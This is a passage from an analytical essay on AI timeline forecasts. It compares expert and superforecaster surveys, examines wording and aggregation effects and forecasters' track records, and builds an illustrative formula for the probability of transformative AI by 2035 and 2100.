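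| AI researchers, 2023 | Same | 1,714 | 20% by 2031 | 50% by 2047 | Just under 80% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every job | 774 | 10% by 2037 | 20% by 2051 | Under 50% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | TAI | 1 | Over 10% by 2036 | 50% by 2060 | About 67% |
| Metaculus users, October 2022 | AGI | 314 | 29% by 2030 | 63% by 2050 | 83% |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 27–32 | 1% by 2030 | 21% by 2050 | 75% |
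| Tournament experts, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 12–15 | 3% by 2030 | 46% by 2050 | 85% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes a hard Turing test | 8 | 31% by 2030 | 63% by 2050 | 81% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | At least 264, including the superforecasters | 20% by 2039 | 40% by 2050 | 80% |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | Counted above | Not given | 40% by 2047 | 80% |
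| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 6 | 35–65% before 2028 | Not given | Not given |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 1 | 65% before 2028 | Not given | Not given |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any expert; full automation | 1 | 20% before 2029 (first event) | 50% by 2040 (second event) | Not given |

A near-term forecast sets only a minimum for 2100, so someone who gives 65% by 2028 could give anything from 65% to almost 100% by the end of the century. One person's forecast can span decades even when the median date is near. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance of it happening after October 2070. That forecast assumes development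 proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so allowing for pauses would make the late dates more likely.

### Near-term figures have moved more

In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of matching humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, while the probability for 2100 rose by about five percentage points. Superforecasters' estimates also rose more for mid-century than for 2100. In 2022 they gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100, and in 2026 they gave it 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. This comparison is rough because the 2022 and 2026 groups had different members and used different definitions.

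The 2100 figure moved less partly because a probability of 75% has little room to rise. But odds have no upper limit, and the superforecasters' odds still rose more for mid-century (about 2.6-fold) than for 2100 (about 1.3-fold). Most of the evidence since 2022 has been about how fast present methods are improving. That evidence leads people who already expected AGI this century to expect it sooner, but has less effect on those who think AGI is impossible or that something will stop it.

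Forecasts for late in the century were high long before the current AI boom. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. No later group of researchers or forecasters in the table gives a probability that high, even for 2100. The late-century forecasts have been stable since then, but this is little reassurance because almost nothing that has happened could have tested them.

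The same forecasts also imply a chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100 if it hasn't arrived by 2050, though the forecasters rarely state it. The last column converts that chance into a constant hazard rate.

| Forecast | By 2050 | By 2100 | Chance between 2050 and 2100 if not before | Equivalent chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 46% | 85% | 72% | 2.5% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 21% | 75% | 68% | 2.3% |
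| LEAP experts, 2026 | 40% | 80% | 67% | 2.2% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 40% | 74% | 57% | 1.7% |
| Metaculus users, 2022 | 63% | 83% | 54% | 1.5% |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 63% | 81% | 49% | 1.3% |

The groups' probabilities for AGI by 2050 differ by a factor of three, but all of them give it roughly a 50% to 75% chance of arriving by 2100 if it hasn't arrived by 2050. Cotra's model gives 58%, near the middle of that range. The groups with the highest probabilities for 2050 tend to give AGI the lowest chance of arriving in the following 50 years if it hasn't arrived by then. That is reasonable, since someone who expected present methods to succeed quickly would lower their estimate more if those methods failed.

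These implied rates are well above the 0.5% to 1% a year estimated from the history of AI for routes other than present methods. They can be higher because they also include the chance that present methods succeed late. But probably few respondents considered what the world would look like in 2050 without AGI, and their estimates might be lower if they did.

### How wording changes the answer

The tournament's forecasters also estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100. Growth at 15% doubles the economy every five years, so this is a weaker condition than Cotra's tenfold speed-up. The median superforecaster gave it a 2.75% chance and the median expert 19%. If only AGI could cause such growth, these medians imply that the chance of it following AGI is about 4% for the superforecasters (2.75/75) and about 22% for the experts (19/85).

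Some of this gap reflects a real belief that AGI would not transform the economy, but Hadshar also reports inconsistent answers. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% to "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as growth above 15% in a year. The same number gave a median of 3% to growth above 15% by 2100. For 58 experts, the medians were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so consistent forecasters would have given medians for 2100 at least as high as those for 2070. Mentioning AI in the question seems to have changed what people thought about.

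The later survey is also a reason to doubt the superforecasters' 75% for AGI by 2100. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters put the probability of that at 13% by 2070, even though the smaller group that answered the Bostrom question gave 21% by 2050. The difference could come from the definition or from who chose to answer. Either way, the 75% comes from fewer than half of the tournament's superforecasters.

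In surveys of AI researchers, the largest wording effect comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. In 2023, one set of respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every job, another set gave 2116. A job is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues did not know why they differed so much, but suggested several explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would not suffer major disruption. Respondents to the question about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Some respondents may also have considered how long employers would take to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

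The question about tasks is more relevant to a forecast of TAI, because AI could transform the world long before it could do every job. But if people forecast more carefully when they think about particular jobs, their answers about tasks are too optimistic. That is a good reason to treat the figure of nearly 80% by 2100 as the higher of two estimates from the same survey.

The estimates also depend on the format of the question. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Based on the first group's answers, machines have an even chance of matching people at every task within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the second group. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

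Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers about tasks and jobs and took the median forecast instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Probabilities for the automation of all jobs by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average close to 50% describes very few people's views.

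The method of averaging can also shift a small group's forecast. Samotsvety published 81% for AGI by 2100, but Epoch AI got 89% from the same eight people's forecasts by fitting a curve to each one and combining the odds. A difference of less than ten points between two groups' figures for 2100 may therefore come entirely from how the forecasts were combined.

### A flawed question in LEAP

One of LEAP's first questions, from 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. LEAP's report described this as the chance the average expert gave that scenario, although the question hadn't asked for that probability.

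The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that a panellist's best forecast of the panel's answers can differ from her own probability of the outcome. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is her best answer under squared-error scoring, which the organisers used. Under absolute-error scoring, her best answer would be 20%.

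The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, and its *Introducing LEAP* now also gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that votes can be counted but nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". But rewording the report doesn't reveal how people understood the question when they answered it, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. titotal recommends asking for the plain probability first and adding questions that can be scored.

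Another critic objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no option that matched their view, and this demanding baseline may have raised their other answers.

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI also depends on the panel's future opinion, but its answers are probabilities. This dependence matters less for 2100 than it would for 2030, because experts could easily argue for several years about whether a borderline system counts as AGI but would probably settle the matter within decades.

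### Who has been too slow and who too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of LEAP's panel, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

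| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most LEAP panellists | Time horizon of about 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
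| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

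Other sources support most of these results. The Forecasting Research Institute confirms the time horizon. The revenue figures are less certain because companies count sales through partners differently. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely quoted figure for September had counted these sales in full. Lifland and colleagues, who found that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, work for the group that wrote it.

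Mathematics produced the largest errors. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, though that question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The researchers' survey required a solution without further human input,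 so the guided proof doesn't qualify, but that condition can't explain an error of more than two decades.

People who followed the field closely did better over short periods. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of these respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their accuracy shows that they could extrapolate test scores for a year, but it is weak evidence for their 2030 date.

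Some predictions have been much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions by public figures. Four failed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a 2016 suggestion that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The list is made up of the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate doesn't apply to company leaders in general. Todd's rule of thumb is that events company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

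Most cautious forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that the effect has been small. The superforecasters' record on AI test scores is therefore a poor reason to reject their growth forecasts, although a few years of little economic effect don't confirm a forecast that extends to 2100.

### How little the record reveals about 2100

The seven errors in the table are related. Todd attributes many of his own to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be only a few steps from a high one. A forecaster who made both mistakes would underestimate progress on almost every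 test.

Correcting forecasts that expect AGI too late would still change the probability by 2035 much more than the probability by 2100. Suppose LEAP's experts have the right overall chance of AGI this century but expect it to take twice as long as it will. Halving the wait from 2026 moves their 20% date from 2039 to about 2033 and their 40% date from 2050 to 2038, so the probability by 2038 roughly doubles. The probability by 2100 can rise by at most the remaining 20 points, and it can't rise at all if those points represent the chance that AGI is impossible or permanently prevented.

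Recent results also test only forecasts of progress with present methods over a year or two. They don't show how well anyone can judge the odds of a long ban, the success of a new approach in the 2060s, or the economy's response to AGI over several decades. No forecaster has a track record on 75-year questions about technology, and no one making these forecasts now will have one in time for it to be useful.

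A single piece of news can also change near-term forecasts. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, thought there was an even chance that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. In November all six people who wrote the group's update expected it in 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, the main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. A change that large may be right for a 2027 forecast, but it should barely affect a forecast for 2100 unless the faster progress also makes a later failure less likely.

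### How much weight to give forecasters

Epoch AI's review compared forecasts from explicit models with forecasts from judgment, and weighted each by how far its staff trusted it.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Judgment, weighted average | 25% | 57% | 88% |

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities but combined the judgments' odds. Averaging the judgments' probabilities instead lowers the judgment-based figure for 2100 from 88% to 85%, so the difference in method explains little of the gap between the models and the judgments.

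The models' 54% is a weighted average of estimates that are all either much higher or much lower. Cotra's model gives 78% by 2100, and a model of when researchers could emulate a human brain gives 88%. Davidson's base rate gives 20%, a model that extrapolates the historical pace of major discoveries in AI gives 15%, and one that treats AI as the economy's next great jump in growth gives 21%. The average mostly reflects the 50% weight that Epoch AI's staff gave Cotra's model. People who forecast by judgment seem to rely much more on models of the technology than on base rates, which would explain why their figures resemble Cotra's.

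These estimates are also not independent of the models or of one another. Hadshar quotes tournament teams whose arguments cited Cotra's revised dates, Karnofsky's forecasts, Metaculus and the AI researcher surveys. Karnofsky had in turn relied on Cotra, Davidson and the 2016 survey. Six groups that agree on roughly 80% therefore provide much less evidence than six independent investigations would.

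AI researchers' expertise also helps less than one might expect. Karnofsky compared relying on them for these forecasts to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The researchers know an important part of the subject, but building a technology is different from predicting its course. The gap between their answers about tasks and jobs, for example, also suggests that they haven't thought hard about the question.

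For AGI by 2100, it seems reasonable to give forecasters about a third of the weight and models about two-thirds, after adjusting the models for bottlenecks, halts and other routes. Forecasters may notice obstacles or opportunities that a model omits, but nobody can check their reasoning or correct individual inputs. The exact weight hardly matters. If the adjusted models gave 70% and forecasters 80%, giving forecasters a third of the weight would produce 73%, and giving them half would produce 75%.

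For the 2030s, forecasters should get closer to half the weight, because recent results give some basis for choosing among them. Those who have kept up with measured trends should get more weight than broad panels, and a forecaster who has moved their dates earlier at every update should consider moving them even earlier.

A growth definition is the hard case because the choice of weight makes a large difference. If the adjusted models gave a 50% chance of tenfold faster growth by 2100 and forecasters gave 10%, a weight of one-third on the forecasters would give 37%, and a weight of one-fifth would give 42%. The lower weight is better supported because the available growth forecasts date from 2022, few experts contributed to the tournament's figure, and the follow-up survey gave a lower probability for the later date than for the earlier one. The forecasters' doubts are still a reason to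 assign a lower probability under a growth definition than under a capability definition, even with most of a century for the economy to respond.

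## Combining the steps into a range for 2100 and comparing it with 2035

A short formula can combine the chance that present methods lead to TAI, the chance that other routes do so instead, and the chance that something halts AI development first. The worked example is illustrative, and readers who disagree with an input can change it and recalculate.

### The formula

Let *t* be the number of years from the end of 2026. The probability of TAI within that time is

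*P*(*t*) = *g*(1 − *s*)[*aF*(*t*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*^(−*ht*))].

- *a* is the chance that present methods can lead to TAI at all, however long they take.
- *F*(*t*) is the chance that they succeed within *t* years, if they can succeed at all.
- *h* is the yearly rate at which other routes succeed in worlds where present methods can't.
- *s* is the chance that a lasting halt to AI development comes first.
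- *g* is the chance that the resulting AI meets a growth definition. Under a capability definition, *g* is 1.

The formula 1 − *e*^(−*ht*) converts a yearly rate *h* into a cumulative probability over *t* years. For small rates, it gives almost the same result as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

For 2100, *t* is 74. Suppose *a* is 0.7, *F* is 0.98, *h* is 1% and *s* is 0.05. Present methods contribute 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686. Other routes have a 52% chance of succeeding in 74 years, but they count only in the 30% of cases where present methods can't work, so they contribute 0.157. The two add up to 0.843, and multiplying by 0.95 to allow for a halt gives 80%.

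The formula leaves out cases where another route succeeds first even though present methods would have worked eventually. Including them would add at most three percentage points to the central figure for 2035 and less than one to the figure for 2100.

### The inputs and the results

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, present methods can work | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| *F* by 2035 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
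| *F* by 2100 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| *h*, other routes each year | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| *s* by 2035 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| *s* by 2100 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **TAI by 2035, capability definition** | **10%** | **37%** | **74%** |
| **TAI by 2100, capability definition** | **48%** | **80%** | **96%** |

The high value of *a* matches Cotra's 10% probability that no affordable amount of compute is enough. The low value suits someone who shares many researchers' doubts about scaling and thinks present methods may never master work that nobody can score reliably. The central value is closer to the high one because models have been improving at such work, though they still fall short in real jobs.

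The high value for *F* by 2035 assumes that AI performance in real jobs keeps improving about as fast as METR's time horizons. The low value assumes that growth in compute slows after 2029 and that performance on open-ended work improves much more slowly than test scores. Going far below 0.2 would mean trusting forecasters who have so far expected progress to be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and finds that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

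By 2100, *F* is close to 1 in every column, because even a delay of several decades would leave present methods time to succeed. A pause or obstacle lowers *F* if it is temporary and *a* if it is permanent.

The central value of *h* is based on two paradigm changes in 70 years and assumes that one new paradigm in three is enough for TAI. The low value is close to what Davidson's more optimistic inputs imply. The high value requires either nearly every new paradigm to be enough or research to become much more productive.

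A value of 0.02 for *s* by 2100 covers little more than a global catastrophe that ends AI research for the rest of the century. A value of 0.15 adds a serious chance that governments ban the technology and enforce the ban for decades. The values for 2035 are smaller because a halt has less time to begin.

The low column combines several cautious inputs and the high column several bold ones, while most forecasters will be cautious about some inputs and bold about others. But the cautious inputs tend to go together. If TAI is much harder than people think, both *a* and *h* should be low, so the low column is more plausible than it would be if the inputs were unrelated.

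### Which inputs matter for each date

The next table starts from the central column and moves one input at a time across its range.

| Input varied | TAI by 2035 | Difference | TAI by 2100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, from 0.4 to 0.9 | 25% to 45% | 20 points | 67% to 89% | 22 points |
| *F*, from low to high | 16% to 57% | 41 points | 78% to 81% | 3 points |
| *h*, from 0.5% to 3% | 36% to 41% | 6 points | 74% to 91% | 17 points |
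| *s*, from high to low | 36% to 37% | 2 points | 72% to 83% | 11 points |

The 2035 forecast depends mostly on how fast present methods advance, which barely affects the 2100 forecast. The 2100 forecast depends far more on the rate at which other routes succeed and the chance of a lasting halt. Whether present methods can work at all matters about equally for both dates.

The full range for 2035 is 64 points wide, compared with 48 for 2100. This is partly because the 2100 figures are close to 100% and have little room to rise. Measured in odds, the two ranges are almost equally wide, since the high column's odds are about 25 times the low column's for both dates. The 2035 forecast is therefore about as uncertain as the 2100 one, though for different reasons, and we will learn its outcome much sooner.

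Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a separate model, shows a similar pattern. It estimates how much compute TAI needs from how language models improve with size, instead of from biology. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default inputs give TAI a 70% chance by 2050. Replacing some of those inputs with the tournament's forecasts lowers that to 38%, but lowers the figure for 2100 only from 80% to 66%.

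### What a growth definition does to the range

Under a growth definition, every figure has to be multiplied by *g*.

| *g* | Low, by 2100 | Central, by 2100 | High, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (capability definition) | 48% | 80% | 96% |
| 2/3 | 32% | 53% | 64% |
| 1/3 | 16% | 27% | 32% |
| 1/10 | 5% | 8% | 10% |

If *g* is one-third, even the high column for the strict growth definition is below the low column for the capability definition. Anyone using the strict growth definition therefore needs to put at least as much effort into estimating *g* as into all the other inputs combined.

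Economists' forecasts point to a low *g*, at least by mid-century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. One question described a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI performs at the level of a highly competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks. In that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the period to 2050. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%.

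LEAP's panel was a little more open to fast growth. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Cotra's definition requires growth of about 32% for the whole world, so these forecasts imply a *g* well below one-tenth by 2050.

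The economists' reasons are less persuasive for 2100. They expected productivity to rise only decades after AI was adopted, and pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Such delays could hold growth down in 2050 but be long over by 2090. Some also expected an ageing population to slow growth, which is a weak argument if machines can do the missing workers' jobs. Their best argument for a permanently low *g* is that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10% a year.

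For the strict definition, a *g* between one-tenth and two-thirds by 2100 seems defensible. For the broad definition, which requires an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's, *g* should be much closer to 1. AI that could do most human work would probably change society that much within a few decades, even if the economy grew by only 7% a year.

The value of *g* also has to be lower for 2035 than for 2100, because the economy has much less time to respond.

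### What it takes to get below 35% or above 95%

A forecaster who gives TAI less than a 35% chance by 2100 has to reject at least one input in the low column. The table shows how much a single input would have to change to bring the result down to 35%.

| Input changed | Starting from the low column | Starting from the central column |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.16 | Not possible |
| *h* | 0.07% a year | Not possible |
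| *s* | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| *g* | 0.73 | 0.44 |

With the central column's other inputs, someone certain that present methods will fail would still get about 50% from other routes alone. To get a much lower figure, the sceptic also has to assume a low rate for those routes. If *a* is zero and *h* is 0.27% a year, the rate from Davidson's central inputs, the formula gives 18% before subtracting for halts, which is close to the base rate of 17%.

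The easiest way to get below 35% is to lower *g*. A sceptic who expects very capable AI this century but ordinary economic growth could set *g* to one-third, keep every other central estimate, and give TAI a 27% chance. This sceptic and a forecaster who gives TAI an 80% chance disagree about economic growth rather than AI capabilities.

At the high end, no estimate can exceed 1 − *s*, so a forecaster who says 95% must give a lasting halt less than a 5% chance, and in practice even less, because the other inputs also fall short of certainty. The high column reaches 96%, but returning only one input to its central value lowers the result to 93% for *s*, 92% for *h*, or 94% for *a*. An estimate above 95% therefore requires confidence that present methods will probably work, that researchers would find something else fairly quickly if they didn't, and that nothing will stop the research. Fast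 progress in 2026 is good evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the other two.

### If no one has built TAI by 2035

Forecasters can check their 2035 and 2100 estimates against each other by calculating the implied chance of TAI by 2100 if it hasn't arrived by 2035, then asking whether they believe the result. In the central column, that chance is (0.80 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37), or 68%.

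| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2100, if not by 2035 | 42% | 68% | 85% |
| Average yearly chance up to 2035 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Average yearly chance from 2036 to 2100 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Chance that present methods can work, as judged today | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| The same chance after nothing by 2035 | 36% | 56% | 70% |

The last row uses Bayes' rule and ignores halts. In the central column, present methods had an even chance of succeeding by 2035 if they could succeed at all, so failure by then is moderate evidence against them. The probability falls further in the high column because a forecaster who was confident of early success should be more surprised by failure. In the low column, the forecaster never thought success by 2035 was likely, so failure changes the estimate only slightly.

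The yearly chance falls after 2035 in every column, most steeply in the high one. This fits the expected slowdown in compute growth. The central rate of 1.8% is within the range of 1.3% to 2.5% implied by forecasters' estimates for the second half of the century, although those estimates start in 2050 rather than 2035.

In the central case, nearly three-quarters of the probability that TAI arrives after 2035 comes from present methods succeeding late. If TAI has not arrived by 2036, that alone would not mean neural networks had failed, since they may only need more time.

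Nine years without TAI would lower the long-run probability, but they could still raise the chance of its arriving in the following year. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain how this happens with a letter that may be in a desk. The desk has eight drawers, and there is an 80% chance that the letter is in one of them, with each drawer equally likely. If *L* is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk and *n* is the number of drawers, then after *i* empty drawers the chance that it is in the desk is

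*L*(*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *iL*),

and the chance that it is in the next drawer is *L*/(*n* − *iL*).

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is somewhere else, but also leaves fewer places in the desk where it could be.

Suppose a forecaster gives present methods a 70% chance of working and thinks success is equally likely in each of the 18 years from 2027 to 2044. After nine years of failure, the chance that present methods will ever work has fallen from 70% to 54%, but the chance of success in the next year has risen from 3.9% to 6.0%. In 2036, the forecaster could therefore consistently say that TAI is less likely this century than it once seemed, but more likely in the next year than it was in any previous year.

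The drawer analogy is weaker if success is not equally likely in each year. If rapid growth in compute makes the years before 2030 the most promising, a forecaster searches the most likely drawers first, and if those are empty, the chances of success in the next year and within the century can both fall. The number of drawers is also unknown, because nobody can name a year by which present methods must work if they ever will.

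### Updating both forecasts on the same news

A forecaster who learns something new about AI should identify which input it changes, then recalculate the estimates for both dates. The next table shows these recalculations for the central column.

| News | Input changed | TAI by 2035 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% | 80% |
| Progress with present methods speeds up | *F* by 2035 rises to 0.7 | 51% | 80% |
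| Investment in AI collapses for several years | *F* by 2035 falls to 0.3 | 23% | 80% |
| Models also become good at open-ended research | *F* by 2035 rises to 0.7 and *a* to 0.8 | 57% | 84% |
| A new approach gives excellent early results | *h* rises to 2% | 39% | 87% |

News about the speed of progress can move the probability of TAI by 2035 by 14 points without changing the probability by 2100. But the forecaster then has to accept a change in the chance of TAI by 2100 if it hasn't come by 2035. If the 2035 probability rises to 51% and the 2100 probability stays at 80%, that chance falls from 68% to 60%. This is reasonable, because faster progress makes a failure to reach TAI by 2035 more surprising.

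The forum post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks how a number of forecasters changed their near-term AGI predictions. They moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and mostly later in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Most of the news behind these changes was about how quickly current methods were improving, so forecasts for 2100 should have moved much less.

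### Extending a near-term curve to 2100

Extrapolating to 2100 from a curve fitted to forecasts for the next few decades is a common mistake, because it assumes that the conditions behind fast progress will last and that it is certain present methods can work. In the central column, TAI has an average chance of 5% a year until 2035. Continuing at that rate would give 98% by 2100 instead of 80%.

Published figures contain the same mistake. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 review of forecasts, lists the probabilities that Cotra gave in 2022: 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Epoch AI's own review lists her as giving 97% by 2100. Where a forecaster had given no figure for a date, Epoch AI estimated one by fitting a smooth curve to the others, and warned that the results might not capture people's beliefs.

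Her stated figures imply a yearly chance of about 6% between 2036 and 2040, falling to 2.2% in the 2040s. For the total to reach 97% by 2100, the yearly chance would have to rise again to about 5% and stay there for 50 years. The total would be 87% if the yearly chance stayed at 2.2%, and 76% if it fell to 1%.

Extending a curve backwards is just as risky, because a forecast for late in the century doesn't determine how much of the probability falls in the next few years. Karnofsky gave TAI a more than 10% chance by 2036, while Epoch AI's curve, fitted only to his figures for 2060 and 2100, gives 24% by 2030.

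### Multiplying obstacles that overlap

Listing many obstacles and multiplying the chances of passing each one can make almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

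Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have gone well. Such probabilities are hard to estimate because success at the earlier stages can mean that the forecaster's original view was wrong. If Trump won four surprising victories, for example, then Silver's view of the race was wrong. People also tend to choose moderate probabilities for each stage, so a longer list produces a smaller answer. And they may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.

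The best-known example about AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), the full version of the essay that doubted AI could learn quickly enough. Its definition requires AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and for less than $25 an hour. This is a higher bar than the capability definitions, which don't require wide deployment.

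| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
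| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one reader objected that the steps can make up for one another. The reader compared the method to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, on the grounds that each of the five must be above average. The correct chance is 1 in 2, because high values can offset low ones. Similarly, much better algorithms would make expensive chips less of a problem. A co-author replied that the essay's probabilities were conditional and already allowed for such effects.

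A simple test is to combine the steps that overlap. Efficient algorithms would help with the first three steps and also reduce the number of chips needed, so suppose that whenever the hardest of these four steps succeeds, the other three do too. The chance that all four succeed is then 16% instead of 1.8%, and the total rises from 0.4% to 3.6%. If the five kinds of derailment also overlap completely, for example because the same international crisis causes the war, the regulation and the depression, the total rises to 6.7%, 17 times the original figure.

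Assuming complete overlap is too generous, so 6.7% is an upper limit for these inputs. The total is still low mostly because of the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based that figure on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Raising the 16% to 50%, while keeping the overlaps, would make fast learning the least likely of the four steps and bring the total to 17%. The estimate of less than 1% therefore depends on treating overlapping steps as separate and on an unusually high estimate of how much computation a brain performs.

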